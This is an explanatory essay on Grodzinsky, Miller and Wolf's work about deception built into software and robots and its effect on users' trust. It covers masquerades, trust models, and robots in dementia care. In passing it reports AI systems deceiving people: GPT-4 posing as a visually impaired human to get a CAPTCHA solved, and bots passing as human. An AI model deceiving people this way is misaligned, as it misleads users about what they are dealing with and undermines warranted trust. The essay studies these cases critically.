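# Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf on Software Built to Deceive and Its Effect on Trust

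## The 2015 paper and what it counts as deception

*Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust* (2015) is a paper in computer ethics, the branch of applied ethics that deals with how people make and use computing technology. It is about deception that developers build into software and robots, and how that deception affects users' trust. Frances Grodzinsky of Sacred Heart University, Keith Miller of the University of Missouri–St. Louis and Marty Wolf of Bemidji State University wrote it. *Philosophy & Technology* published it online in February 2014 and in print in March 2015, in a special issue of papers from a 2013 computer ethics conference. Taddeo and Buchanan (2015) introduce the issue in *Information Societies, Ethical Enquiries*.

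In their abstract, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf ask two main questions: what deception is, and when it is permissible for the developer of a computer artifact to be deceptive in developing it. They also ask whether developers use deception to gain our trust, and whether trust is warranted when it comes from technological "enchantment", the pull of a lifelike machine. Finally, they ask how deception changes when machines take part in it, and what their developers are then responsible for.

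Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf examine deception from the developer's side. They had explained why four years earlier in *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust* (2011), where they complained that research on trust too often looked at the machines and the people who meet them after release, and left out the people who design and deploy them. Focusing on the developer also has a practical advantage, because a user may have no way to find out what they are dealing with, whereas the developer always knows and decides how much to tell them.

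The 2015 paper belongs to a longer series. In *It's Not Nice to Fool Humans*, Miller (2010) put the problem of computers that pass for human to the IT professionals who would build and deploy them. In *Behind the Mask*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2012) asked whether it is evil for a machine to pass as a human. The definition of deception used below comes from the 2015 paper, but much of the vocabulary and the whole range of cases come from the 2012 conference paper.

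### The authors' terms

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf define an artificial agent as software or a robot that interacts, acts with some autonomy and adapts. A developer is whoever makes it, from a single programmer to a corporation. E-trust is trust that people form through digital means, including trust where one party is an artificial agent.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses "level of abstraction" for the set of features, or observables, that someone can see when describing a system. For example, the engineer who built a clinic's automated booking line can see "this is not a human" among its features, but a patient who calls may hear only a pleasant voice, a first name and a run of sensible answers. The feature "not a human" is missing at the patient's level of abstraction, though nothing the patient does observe is wrong. Miller and colleagues make this observable the key to their analysis.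 They note that it is always present for the developer, so on their account a developer who builds a human impostor hides a single fact from the user.

### The definition

Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, discuss the 2015 definition alongside several others. As they report it, deception occurs if a machine's behaviour leads another agent to believe, or act as if, the machine is human or "some other carbon-based life form". The last phrase extends the definition beyond talking software to robot dogs and robot seals.

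Under the 2015 definition, a machine can deceive without any intention of its own. The definition depends on behaviour and its effect, so a recorded voice can qualify. This avoids a circularity that Danaher points out in *Robot Betrayal*. Philosophers usually define deception partly by the deceiver's beliefs and intentions, but whether a robot has beliefs and intentions is one of the things it may mislead people about. The main interest of Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, as Sharkey and Sharkey quote them, is "an intentional, successful attempt by developers to deceive users". Their definition is wider than that, since it also covers a likeness that fools people by accident.

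Both formulations count only successful attempts as deception, so a machine that tries to pass for human but convinces nobody has not deceived anyone. The deceived party is "another agent", which need not be a person. A bot that gets past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to tell people from programs, leads the website's software to treat it as human. It would be odd to say the software believes the bot is human, which may be one reason the definition includes "act as if".

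More troublingly, the phrase may mean that a user who knows the truth but acts as if they didn't still counts as deceived. Miller and colleagues had described how people handle a new device warily at first, then rely on it more and think about it less as it proves reliable, until they are close to the state of someone who never knew it was a machine. Regular reminders that it is a machine may not register. Their example comes from Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers. She found that nursing-home residents had grown too attached to robot babies and pets for her to take them back. One resident said of a robot, "She listens to me".

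The definition as reported sets no threshold for how much conduct should count. People say "thank you" to voice assistants out of habit, and it would be silly to call each of them deceived. A sensible threshold would require conduct that burdens the user and makes sense only if the machine is alive. One of the 2012 examples meets both conditions, because someone on Twitter agonises over whether to unfollow an account, for fear of hurting its feelings, when the account is a bot.

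### The range of masquerades, and a test

In the 2012 paper, a masquerade is a situation in which a person cannot tell whether a machine is human. It may last a second or two, as when someone mistakes a recorded telephone voice for a live one, or much longer. At one extreme, a developer builds a machine to pass as human and to answer falsely when someone asks. A less blatant machine coyly dodges the question. Another keeps up the pretence until someone asks directly, then tells the truth. At the other extreme, a machine regularly announces that it is a machine but goes on acting like a person. Miller and colleagues add the case of a machine that learns to dodge the question after release, though its developer neither programmed nor trained it to, and they say this raises further questions.

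"Masquerade" is a strange label for a machine that tells its users what it is. The label makes sense only if it covers users who act as if the machine were something else, as well as users who believe it is. The 2012 paper already pairs acting with believing when it describes the user who has stopped noticing what the machine is.

The 2012 authors did not turn their range into a procedure, but a reviewer could. For a voice assistant that answers a company's telephone, it might run like this:

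1. Listen to the first half minute as a caller would, and write down everything that bears on whether the speaker is human: the name, the pauses, the small noises of hesitation, any announcement. This fixes the caller's level of abstraction.
2. Ask whether it is a person. Ask in several wordings, early and late in the call, once as a joke and once in distress. A false "yes" puts the assistant at the worst end of the range. A true answer puts it in the middle, and the masquerade still holds for every caller who never thinks to ask.
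3. Where the assistant does tell the truth, watch what callers do next. Do they apologise for ringing so late, or stay on the line so as not to seem rude?
4. Repeat the second and third steps at intervals after release, and on every new version. This matters most for what Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, call learning software: software that changes its program in response to its interactions.

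The second step will often produce an answer that fits nowhere on the range, because many systems have no reply to the question. Miller and colleagues observe that call-centre software traditionally has no information about the fact that it isn't human. They find this reasonable for crude systems, but less so as systems become more convincing. If an assistant responds to "Are you a real person?" with "Sorry, I didn't catch that", it has dodged the question as far as the caller can tell, and a reviewer should record it as a dodge even if nobody planned it.

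The test places an assistant on a range without condemning it. The 2012 paper describes the behaviour of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, as deceptive but not evil, because it matched what users expected.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) instead grades systems by what they claim about themselves. Level 0 systems claim nothing human. Level 1 systems have human features but regularly state that they are machines. Level 2 systems use "I" and imply purposes of their own without correcting the user, and Level 3 systems claim feelings or a lasting self. An app that says it is software whenever someone asks, and also tells its user "I miss you", does fairly well on the 2012 range but is at Level 3 on the newer scale.

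They also differ on how deception can be corrected. For Babel and colleagues, a robot vacuum cleaner that says it loves to vacuum can return to Level 1 by adding one sentence saying that it cannot love anything. If Miller and colleagues are right that reminders may not register, one sentence will not be enough, and only the third step of the test would reveal this. Reviewers of companion apps would benefit from using both scales.

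### Deception without a deceiver, and deception as theatre

Sharkey and Sharkey go further than Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf on intention. They hold that deception can happen even if nobody, developer or machine, intended it, and they argue this by looking at the deceived party. Birds avoid the edible viceroy butterfly because it has the markings of a butterfly they recognise as inedible, though no one intended to deceive them. Some people with dementia who are given ordinary baby dolls in care homes come to believe the doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own beds for it, though its makers meant it as a toy. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, likewise holds that robot deception is best understood through its effects on the recipient.

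The accounts differ on Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use for therapy. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, whom Sharkey and Sharkey criticise, see no deception in it, because deception would require an intentionally produced false belief that Paro is a real seal, and Paro can comfort people without one. Sharkey and Sharkey see deception wherever the robot gives someone the illusion that it has feelings or a mind, so they would count a resident as deceived if she knows Paro is a machine but thinks it is fond of her. Under the 2015 definition, the answer depends on whether she also treats it as alive, which she very likely does. If she instead has no false beliefs and strokes Paro because it is pleasant, she may still count as deceived under a literal reading of the 2015 definition. Sharkey and Sharkey's focus on false belief gives the better answer in this case, which is that she is not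 deceived.

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, prefers not to frame the matter as deception. His 2018 paper, *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, starts from a comparison between interface design and stage magic that the software designer Bruce Tognazzini drew in 1993. Tognazzini separated the magician's reality, full of sleights and gimmicks, from the spectators' reality, in which the laws of nature fail. He thought the trick honest so long as the magician claims no supernatural powers outside the theatre. Coeckelbergh objects to ranking one of these realities above the other. He argues that someone who talks to a robot has a single experience, which the user, the designer and the robot produce together. He asks instead what performance they are putting on and whether it is good for the people in it. In his view, designers are responsible for the roles and stories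 that their products set up, and users share some of that responsibility, but machines bear none.

This account fits the resident who strokes Paro knowing that it is a robot. She is taking part in a performance, and "deceived" is the wrong word for her. The account fits the clinic's caller much less well, because he does not know that there is a performance. Coeckelbergh partly concedes this. He says that a performance that fails to convince need not be a problem if everyone knew it was a show, but that it is a problem if somebody claimed that the machine has emotions. That brings back most of what people use the word "deception" for, namely who knew what and who told them. Sharkey and Sharkey similarly reply that the comparison with magic works for an audience that knows something about robots, but less well for young children or older people with cognitive limitations.

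### Too wide or too narrow?

Puppets are not a counterexample to the 2015 definition. A good puppeteer has the audience treating a puppet as alive, but the puppet does not act on its own, so it is not an artificial agent. Video games are harder to dismiss. A player who shouts a warning to a computer-controlled companion is acting as if the companion were alive, so on a literal reading of the definition, every absorbing game counts as deceptive.

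Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf would probably accept this. In 2012 they described a robot Abraham Lincoln in a museum as a mild and benign sort of "deception", with the word in quotation marks, and they named entertainment among the settings where such deceptions turn out well overall. But they also treat a programmed deception as unacceptable unless its developer can justify an exception, so under their broad definition even a game needs a justification. One sentence is enough for a game, but a companion app that earns its money from users who treat it as alive would need a much longer justification.

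Danaher gives another reason to think the definition is too broad. He distinguishes false signals about the outside world, signals of an inner state or capacity that the robot lacks, and the hiding of a capacity that it has. He thinks signals of a missing inner state are mostly not deception, because we should judge what inner states a robot has mainly by its outward behaviour. If he is right, much of what the 2015 definition counts as deception by affectionate robots is not deception. His argument does little to defend an assistant that says it is a human being, though, since being human is not a matter of behaviour.

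The more serious worry is that the definition is too narrow. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples, describes how the language model GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it by posing as a human with a vision disability. The 2015 definition covers that case. The survey also describes Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed human players into folding. The definition does not cover this bluff, because it was about cards. It also does not cover a shopping assistant that misstates a price, or a robot that turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Some of the cases it leaves out involve no falsehood. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an agent can change someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose.

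As Sharkey and Sharkey report the definition, a machine that passes for something living is deceptive, but deception isn't limited to such cases. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf are mainly interested in developers' intentional and successful attempts to deceive users, whether or not the software passes as human. Programming an assistant to misquote prices would therefore count. After the masquerade test, a reviewer also needs to ask whether the developer meant users to believe anything else that is false. An assistant could say in its first sentence that it is a machine, answer every question about its nature truthfully, and still mislead callers about the price of the cheapest ticket.

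## How a built-in deception affects trust

A caller who buys a ticket because an assistant lied to him loses some money. He has also trusted someone he shouldn't have, and it isn't obvious whether he trusted the assistant, the airline or the programmers. Grodzinsky and colleagues answered this question in their 2011 paper, which sets out a model of trust for people who build artificial agents.

### The 2011 model

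Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf adapt their definition of trust from the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo. They define it as one party's decision to delegate to another something that matters for a goal. The trusting party expects to gain and runs a risk. The less it knows about the other party, the higher the risk, and the more trust the decision takes. The other party may not know that it is trusted. Good outcomes encourage further trust. Either party can be a person or an artificial agent, so a program that picks an online seller by checking past deliveries also counts as trusting.

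The model divides trust into eight classes. A person can trust another person or an artificial agent, and an agent can trust a person or another agent. Each of these four types of interaction can take place face to face or through a digital medium. The classes are so broad that a three-year-old who trusts her mother to feed her belongs in the same one as an employee who trusts his employer to pay him, so the developer has to add the social setting case by case.

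Deception does harm because people rely on what they think they know when they decide which risks to accept. A patient who mistakes a clinic's automated booking line for a human receptionist knows less than he thinks, so he takes a bigger risk than he agreed to.

Grodzinsky and colleagues argue that trusting an agent also means trusting its makers. Their best example is robots.txt, a small text file that website owners use to ask automated search programs, or bots, to stay out of parts of a site. Nothing enforces the request, but millions of owners posted the file anyway, and some tried to shame the people whose bots ignored it. Shaming a bot would make no sense, so the owners must have been trusting its programmers.

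Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller (2024), in *Generative AI and Its Implications for Definitions of Trust*, later added this to the model. Wherever a person trusts an agent, a line now runs from that person to the developers, dotted because the person may be unaware of the connection. Developers include anyone who builds the agent into a service, even if they would prefer not to be involved. The revision also adds training data, which users trust without thinking about it, and a partner of unknown type, marked "?", for online exchanges in which one side cannot tell whether the other is a person or a machine. Wolf and colleagues consider trust in such a partner riskier than trust in a known person or a known machine.

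Many philosophers deny that anyone can trust a machine. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, surveys their arguments, which often start from Katherine Hawley's contrast between trust and reliance. You may feel betrayed if a friend carelessly breaks a vase you left with her, but only disappointed if a shelf collapses under it, because you relied on the shelf without trusting it. Donati thinks that agents whose decisions carry moral stakes, such as driverless cars, fall somewhere between people we can trust and objects we can only rely on.

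The objection weakens the 2011 model less than it might seem to. If the shelf's maker knew it would collapse and sold it as sturdy, you would have every reason to feel betrayed by the maker. Intentional deception in software is similar, so someone who prefers to speak of "relying" on the machine can still accept that its developer has broken a user's trust.

### Whether enchanted trust is warranted

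People avoid agents they distrust, so developers have a commercial reason to win trust, and deception is one way to win it. In the 2015 paper, Grodzinsky and colleagues ask whether trust produced by technological "enchantment" is warranted. As Coeckelbergh notes, Turkle opens *Alone Together* with a line from Plato, "Everything that deceives may be said to enchant", and the anthropologist Alfred Gell wrote about technology's power to enchant.

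The 2011 definition of trust as delegation under risk suggests that trust is warranted when the user's reasons for it are relevant to whether the agent will do the job. A resident's delight in a robot pet is some evidence that the pet will comfort her, but not that it will call a nurse.

The companion papers go further and suggest that a human manner can count against an agent. In 2011 Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued that making agents more human-like adds complexity, which brings faults and makes an agent's decisions harder to inspect. Miller and colleagues added in 2012 that a developer intent on making a robot pass for human may pay less attention to whether its actions are right. This part of the case is probably weaker now, because a modern chatbot gets its fluency and much of its competence from the same training. Its human manner is no longer much of a sign that the developer neglected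 something else, though it still isn't a good reason to trust the chatbot with a prescription.

### How the knowledge wears off

Miller and colleagues doubt that telling users the truth ends enchantment, since on their account users stop examining a device once it has proved reliable. When users stop thinking critically about the device, they also stop considering that it is a machine. They could still state that fact if asked, but it no longer guides what they do, and a reminder becomes part of the familiar routine.

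Miller and colleagues follow Floridi in separating accountability from responsibility. A machine can be accountable as the source of an action, but Floridi reserves responsibility for human beings and perhaps for groups that include one. With a human partner, the user knows that somebody can bear responsibility. Miller and colleagues think that a user who has come to treat a robot the same way expects it to bear responsibility, although it cannot, and may overlook the developer, who can.

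Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf offer weak evidence that the knowledge fades. The nursing-home residents who would not give up Turkle's robot babies and pets had clearly grown attached to them, which shows that knowing a thing is a robot doesn't prevent attachment. But the residents may have been attached from the first afternoon, so their attachment doesn't show that the knowledge faded.

Sætra describes a different process, which he calls partial deception. A person knows what the device is but subconsciously cannot help reacting to it as if it were alive. He compares this to the way a poster of eyes reduces antisocial behaviour. The person's knowledge does not need to wear off for this to happen. ELIZA, the simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, fits this account well, because people credited it with empathy even when they knew what it was.

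The two accounts imply different effects for reminders. If Miller and colleagues are right, a reminder should work in the first week and lose its effect by the third month. If Sætra is right, a reminder should have little effect on the user's emotional reactions at any time, though it may still help with deliberate choices. A developer could easily test this by comparing how new and long-standing users respond to the same notice.

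A study by van Maris and colleagues bears directly on the nursing-home case. According to Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, the study followed older adults over time and found that a robot's pretended emotions made no difference to how attached they became. The sample was small, and van Maris and colleagues warned against generalising from it, but the finding suggests that attachment may depend less on feigned feelings than critics of social robots assume.

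### Misplaced trust and mistaken choices

Judith Simon, who works on the ethics of information technology at the University of Hamburg, writes in *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, that with few exceptions it is right to trust someone or something if and only if they are trustworthy. Deception makes this standard harder to meet because it interferes with our ability to judge who or what is trustworthy. Wolf and colleagues give the example of an employee of a multinational company who sent 25 million dollars to fraudsters after a video call in which everyone else was a deepfake, a synthetic imitation of a real person.

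People can also misplace their trust when nobody is stealing anything. Simon gives the example of a client who mistakes a chatbot for a psychotherapist. The chatbot may say much of what a therapist would, but the client is also relying on the therapist's attitude towards him and on their relationship, which most forms of therapy depend on. Simon argues that the chatbot can provide neither.

Deception can do a separate harm by leading people into bad moral decisions, even if the machine never lets anyone down. Miller and colleagues imagine a robot that passes for human and does only good or neutral things. The people around it still reason from the false premise that it is human. In a minor example, a Twitter user agonises over unfollowing a bot. In a more serious one, which they take from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a fire breaks out in an office and people put their effort into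 saving others who turn out to be robots, so a well-liked robot gets out and human beings die.

The fire is an invented case, and it is most convincing when the rescuers don't know which of their colleagues are machines. Miller and colleagues want it to cover announced masquerades too, which requires someone to go back for a receptionist they know is a robot. People have risked their lives for lesser things, but nobody has shown that they would rescue a known robot at the expense of another person.

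The Twitter bots also did some good. Nanis and colleagues built them to see whether bots could get people to interact with one another, and according to the evidence Miller and colleagues cite, they did. Each bot also gained an average of 62 followers. The same deception can waste one user's time and introduce others to new friends, so a developer should consider both effects.

### Trust between people

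Sætra is mainly concerned with how robot deception affects people who may never have met the robot. He describes a quick way and a slow way that it could reduce trust. In the quick one, someone whom a robot has fooled learns to trust less, and the wariness may extend to other people. In the slow one, robots that imitate eye contact and facial expressions make those signals less informative, and the people who respond to them least gain an advantage. Over time this could weaken a culture that depends on trust, even if nobody notices the deception.

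The slow route is speculative because it requires robots to be a large enough part of social life, for long enough, to change which human dispositions succeed. The quick route is more plausible, but it depends on people discovering the deception and blaming more than the robot for it. Sætra himself says the size of these effects needs empirical study.

Simon describes what can happen when people discover that a chatbot has deceived them. In the best case, their trust in it falls to a level that matches what it can do. In a worse case, they lose trust in the institution that deployed it, or in communication generally, because they no longer feel able to tell people from machines. They may then withhold trust from those who deserve it, and Simon considers this a harm, just as she does trusting those who don't. She extends the point from chatbots that pass for human to exaggerated claims about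 what AI can do, fabricated content, and generative tools built into services such as search. If an email program can write messages as well as find them, a user may wonder whether an email in its search results ever existed.

Some of these harms are already visible. Wolf and colleagues observe that a professor who teaches online used to trust students by default, but might now reasonably distrust each one until there is evidence that the student is a person who does their own work. Miller and colleagues made a similar point about CAPTCHAs in 2012: because some people disguise bots as humans, everybody else has to spend time proving that they are human. Technology Networks' *Could AI Reduce How Much We Trust Other People?* describes a case from research at the University of Gothenburg in which a would-be scammer spent a long time trying to defraud an "elderly man" who was actually a computer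 playing pre-recorded loops. Honest callers could make the same mistake.

### What the experiments found

Sarkadi and colleagues asked whether people trust a deceptive machine less than a deceptive person. They recruited 810 US residents online and kept the 424 who passed the attention checks. Each participant read five short stories about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer and two spokespeople who mislead others as part of the job. These characters were humans for some participants and AI systems for others. The deception benefited the participant, targeted the participant, or involved only other people. In one story, a marketing system exploits many people's belief that a quarter is more than a third.

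On a scale from 0 to 10, participants trusted the AI deceivers 0.01 points less than the human ones, with a standard error of 0.21, so a gap of much more than 0.4 points in either direction is unlikely. Participants whom the agent deceived trusted it 0.35 points less than those in the control condition did. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The survey does not show that deception leaves trust intact, because every agent in it was deceptive and there was no honest agent to compare them with. The participants also knew from the start which agents were machines, so the survey did not test what happens when a machine masquerades as a human. One result bears on Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf's concern with the people behind the machine. Participants assigned 0.53 points less responsibility to whoever benefited from the deception when an AI had carried it out. If that holds outside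 the survey, companies could avoid some blame by having software mislead their customers.

Deception can also affect different kinds of trust differently. Sarkadi and colleagues cite research on people which found that well-meant lies can increase trust in the liar's goodwill while damaging trust in their integrity. A companion robot that flatters its owner might gain her trust in its goodwill but lose her trust in its integrity, which she needs when she asks it about her medication.

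The hardest result for Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf comes from an experiment that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues published in 2019, and that Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* reports. Pairs of players repeatedly and simultaneously chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Betrayal could bring a player a short-term gain, but both did best in the long run if they kept cooperating. A bot played 50 rounds against at least 150 people in each version of the experiment. It was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate when it posed as a person, but it did worse than a human when it played openly as a bot, although its strategy was better for both players. Telling players that they would do better to treat the bot as a human had no effect.

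In one respect, this supports Miller and colleagues, who said a masquerade would change people's decisions. The players made different choices when they knew what they were facing, so hiding it affected what they chose. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that good experience makes people forget they are dealing with a machine. The players had 50 rounds of reasons to trust the bot, and in the words of Talal Rahwan, a senior author of the study, they "just stuck to their prejudice". This may be because 50 rounds of a points game are very different from months with a robot that has a face and a voice. At the least, the forgetting that Miller and colleagues describe doesn't follow from good performance alone.

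The experiment also shows a drawback of honesty, since players who knew their partner was a bot ended up with less cooperation and a worse result. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf could reply that this bot's strategy was good for its partners, but that users outside the laboratory usually can't check whether a bot's strategy is good for them. They could add that the players' distrust was directed at the bot. When people can rely on labels, they can be wary of machines and still trust each other, which makes the spillover that worries Sætra less likely. These replies are fair, but they don't help someone who would have done better with a disguised bot.

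The researchers suggested asking the public for general permission to deceive them occasionally, since asking before each conversation would reveal the deception. The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who was not involved in the study, thinks people should at least be able to find out afterwards. Someone who had given general permission, though, would never know when a developer was using it, so every stranger they dealt with online would become the "?" of the 2024 model.

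## When a developer may build a deception

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf would probably not accept a general permission to deceive, even occasionally. In a 2017 paper on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day, Wolf and colleagues quote their 2015 rule that, by default, "deception is unacceptable" and "benign or beneficial deceptions are exceptions". A developer should have to make a strong case for each deception they plan to build in. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf also wanted a policy framework straight away, because they expected users enchanted by human-like machines to make bad decisions.

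This default prohibition puts the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a company wants its telephone assistant to say "um", and nobody knows whether callers who take it for a person are worse off. If critics had to prove harm, the company could go ahead. Under the default prohibition it can't, because the missing evidence counts against the developer. This seems right, since the developer knows about the deception, but the callers, who would have the most reason to complain, often don't. The developer must also justify each deception separately, so a good reason for the "um" wouldn't justify having the assistant deny that it is a machine.

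The rule as quoted does not specify how much benefit is enough. "Benign" suggests that a harmless deception can qualify even if it helps nobody, while "beneficial" suggests that enough good can make up for some harm. It is also unclear who has to benefit, so a hotel chain could argue that its chatbot's human name is beneficial because guests book more rooms. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, attributes to Grodzinsky and colleagues a view that would block this argument: a deliberate deception can be ethical if the developer means well, the deceived person is better off, and it does not breach their trust.

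### Damage to the infosphere

In 2012, Miller and colleagues judged masquerades by Floridi's information ethics. Floridi treats everything that exists, including people, robots and records, as information, and calls the whole of it the infosphere. Anything in it can be a "moral patient", something that an action can wrong. He calls the destruction or corruption of these things "metaphysical entropy" and considers it the basic evil. But an action is evil only if it leaves the infosphere as a whole worse off. Deleting a fraudulent email, for example, destroys some information but improves the infosphere.

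Miller and colleagues apply this to six pairings of someone who acts and someone, or something, that the action affects.

| Who acts | Who is affected | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Robot | No harm, since developers have built almost all software without any knowledge that it isn't human |
| Robot | User | Possible harm even if the robot behaves well, because the user makes decisions on false information |
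| User | Robot | A user who thinks the robot is human reasons from a false premise; this may be useful in training but harmful elsewhere |
| Developer | User | Hiding that the robot isn't human is a moral act, acceptable in entertainment, experiments and educational displays |
| Robot and its user | Other people | Depends on the purpose: fraud is wrong, but calming a patient may be right |
| Developer and robot | Other people | Siri and the Twitter bots deceive, but are not evil |

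The first pairing includes two robots that might be equally hard to build. Miller and colleagues consider it benign for a robot to pass for Abraham Lincoln in a museum, but not for one to pass for a bank customer to rob the bank. For them, the difference lies in how people use the robots. They reason similarly about robocalls that ask people to wire money or give personal information. The robot and its user are accountable together, but the human who chose to use the robot this way bears the moral responsibility.

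Miller and colleagues excuse Siri and the Twitter bots on the grounds that both behave as users expect and help people connect. This defense is stronger for Siri, because someone who buys an iPhone knows that its assistant is software, whereas the bots' followers may well have expected a person. Those followers made new contacts through the bots, but that doesn't show that the bots behaved as they expected.

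The Twitter bots also show a gap in the method. They appear under several pairings, with different verdicts. Building them did no harm, a follower might waste time worrying about a bot's feelings, and the network gained new connections. Miller and colleagues give no procedure for combining these verdicts. Floridi's strictest standard doesn't help, since an action passes unconditionally only if it never produces any entropy, and hardly any masquerade would pass. The pairings are a good way for developers to find people they have overlooked, but developers still have to decide how much each effect matters.

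### Robots for people with dementia

Miller and colleagues' hardest case is a future care home for people with dementia who are too dangerous for human carers. Human-like robots look after them, and the patients are calmer because they believe the robots are human. The people who run the home know the truth, but the patients have no way of finding out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the deception "may be ethically positive", despite the misinformation.

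They reach this verdict under the fifth pairing, with the home as the robot's user and the patients as other people. The remaining pairings make the case look worse. Building the robots harms no robot, but a patient is also a user in the ordinary sense, and he acts on what he believes. He may confide in his robot carer, or not ask for visitors because he thinks he already has company. If he hits the robot, he may be distressed, thinking he has hurt a woman, although the home chose robots so that nobody would get hurt.

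The developer's effect on the patient raises a more direct conflict. Here, Miller and colleagues say that building a robot to pass for human in person is ethically sound only if users are somehow reminded repeatedly that it is a robot. In the care home, effective reminders would take away the patient's calm. The favourable verdict therefore depends partly on counting the home, not the patient, as the user.

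The last pairing includes people such as a visiting daughter, who might mistake the robot for a nurse and give it a message about her father's pills. Calming her father doesn't require deceiving her, so the home should tell her when she arrives that it is a robot.

Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, sets four criteria that a robot's deception must meet to be permissible. If it does, he thinks it may sometimes even be the right thing to do. Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023), in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, summarise the criteria: the lie should be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, lead to no harm, and be transparent.

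The robots might meet the first criterion, but this depends heavily on the assumption that the patients really are too dangerous for human carers. *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia* includes the argument that passing robots off as humans would hardly be justified even once they look human, because more care from professionals is a better alternative. Miller and colleagues rule out this alternative by stipulation, but an ordinary home could not rule it out just because it cannot fill its vacancies. Cox and colleagues note that some of the deception carers already use may result from a lack of resources, which makes it harder to defend.

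The effect on autonomy is harder to judge. A calmer patient may need less sedation and be able to do more for himself, but Tamir argues that deception can also deprive people of control over their lives, including the choice of whether to accept care from a robot at all. If a patient can no longer decide, Tamir wants a surrogate to go by the patient's earlier wishes, values and best interests. Because people with dementia lose the capacity to decide gradually, carers should keep reassessing it and ask for the patient's own consent whenever possible. If a woman said years ago that she never wanted a machine to bathe her, a surrogate should give that great weight, even if the robot calms her now.

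Whether the robots meet the third criterion depends on what happens when patients discover the truth. Some may be distressed, while others may never find out or may soon forget.

The robots most clearly fail the fourth criterion if "transparent" means that the patient must know, since the patient's calm depends on not knowing. They could pass if only a guardian must know, but that reading would make it easiest to deceive the people least able to protect themselves. The review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* cites authors who think it particularly unethical for a machine to pass as human with someone who has dementia.

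Under Miller and colleagues' approach, a patient's calm can outweigh the misinformation, but Matthias requires all his criteria to be met, so a large benefit under one cannot make up for failing another. His approach protects patients better, but a strict reading, applied to human carers, would forbid some lies that many people would consider kind. For example, if a patient asks for a parent who died long ago, a carer may say "they'll come tomorrow". The advice for early dementia is to keep patients oriented towards reality, but Cox and colleagues explain that this can cause distress in the later stages, and carers may then turn to "therapeutic lying", which means lying for the patient's benefit.

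People who work in dementia care seem less troubled by deception than many ethicists are. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, care professionals and managers focused on how robots affected residents' wellbeing, and they saw a realistic appearance as an advantage. Their views deserve weight because they know the residents. But it is the residents whom the robot deceives, and a robot cat is a much smaller deception than a robot nurse.

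Under the default prohibition, the developer would have to show that patients are calm because they believe the robot is human. They might instead be calm because it speaks gently and never loses patience. If so, an obviously mechanical robot might do just as well. A trial comparing the two would be a natural first step. If it showed no difference, the developer would have no case for the disguise. This fits Tamir's proposal that care robots should use only "minimally-necessary deception".

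### Building a deception and deploying it

In the 2012 paper, Miller and colleagues find no harm in building a deceptive robot and say that its deployment is what needs judging. They also call the built-in deception a moral act and say that it creates an infosphere in which wrongdoing is easier. These views of when a developer does wrong are compatible, though they can look inconsistent, because they concern different moral patients. The robot's inability to say what it is does not harm the robot but may harm a person who later meets it.

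The 2015 rule applies earlier, to deceptions that developers "plan to implement". The 2012 paper by Miller and colleagues already contains one argument for this, the worry that someone could easily turn a morally good masquerade into a bad one. A robot that can play Lincoln convincingly might need only a new face and script to impersonate a living politician. A review of that second use would come after the difficult part of the work was done.

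The argument against requiring developers to justify a deception at the design stage is that they may not know how people will use the product. Miller and colleagues themselves say that context determines the moral significance of deploying a robot, and a company that sells a human-sounding voice to thousands of businesses can't analyse every conversation in advance. The best solution is probably to justify a deception for a particular setting and require a new justification when the setting changes. A business that puts the voice on its telephone line should have to justify the deception too. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf argued in 2008, in a passage that Wolf and colleagues quote, that anyone who deploys an artificial agent shares responsibility with its designers for avoiding harmful consequences.

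### Other rules for permissible deception

Adar, Tan and Teevan use the term "benevolent deception" for deception that benefits the person deceived. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* gives the placebo effect as an example and notes that benevolent deception has always been part of medical care. In an interface, it might be a progress bar that moves smoothly while the work behind it proceeds unevenly. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf could allow the progress bar as an exception. But benefit alone is too weak a test, because a doctor who gives a sugar pill in place of an effective drug harms the patient even if the pill makes the patient feel better. A developer should therefore compare a deception with the best honest design, not just with doing nothing.

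Isaac and Bridewell are more permissive. As Danaher describes their view, a robot deceives when it violates the norms of a conversation to serve an ulterior end. If a friend asks what you think of their poem and you reply that they must have worked hard on it, you have been evasive but stayed within those norms. On their view, a robot's deception is acceptable if its purpose serves a greater good. The familiar human example is lying to the Nazi authorities to protect Jews hiding in the basement.

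Few people would want a robot to tell the truth in that situation, and the default prohibition allows for such exceptions. But Isaac and Bridewell also count smooth social integration as a greater good. A charming machine nearly always fits in more smoothly than a blunt one, so a developer could defend almost any flattery on that basis. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf would at least require the developer to explain why a specific flattery is good for a specific user.

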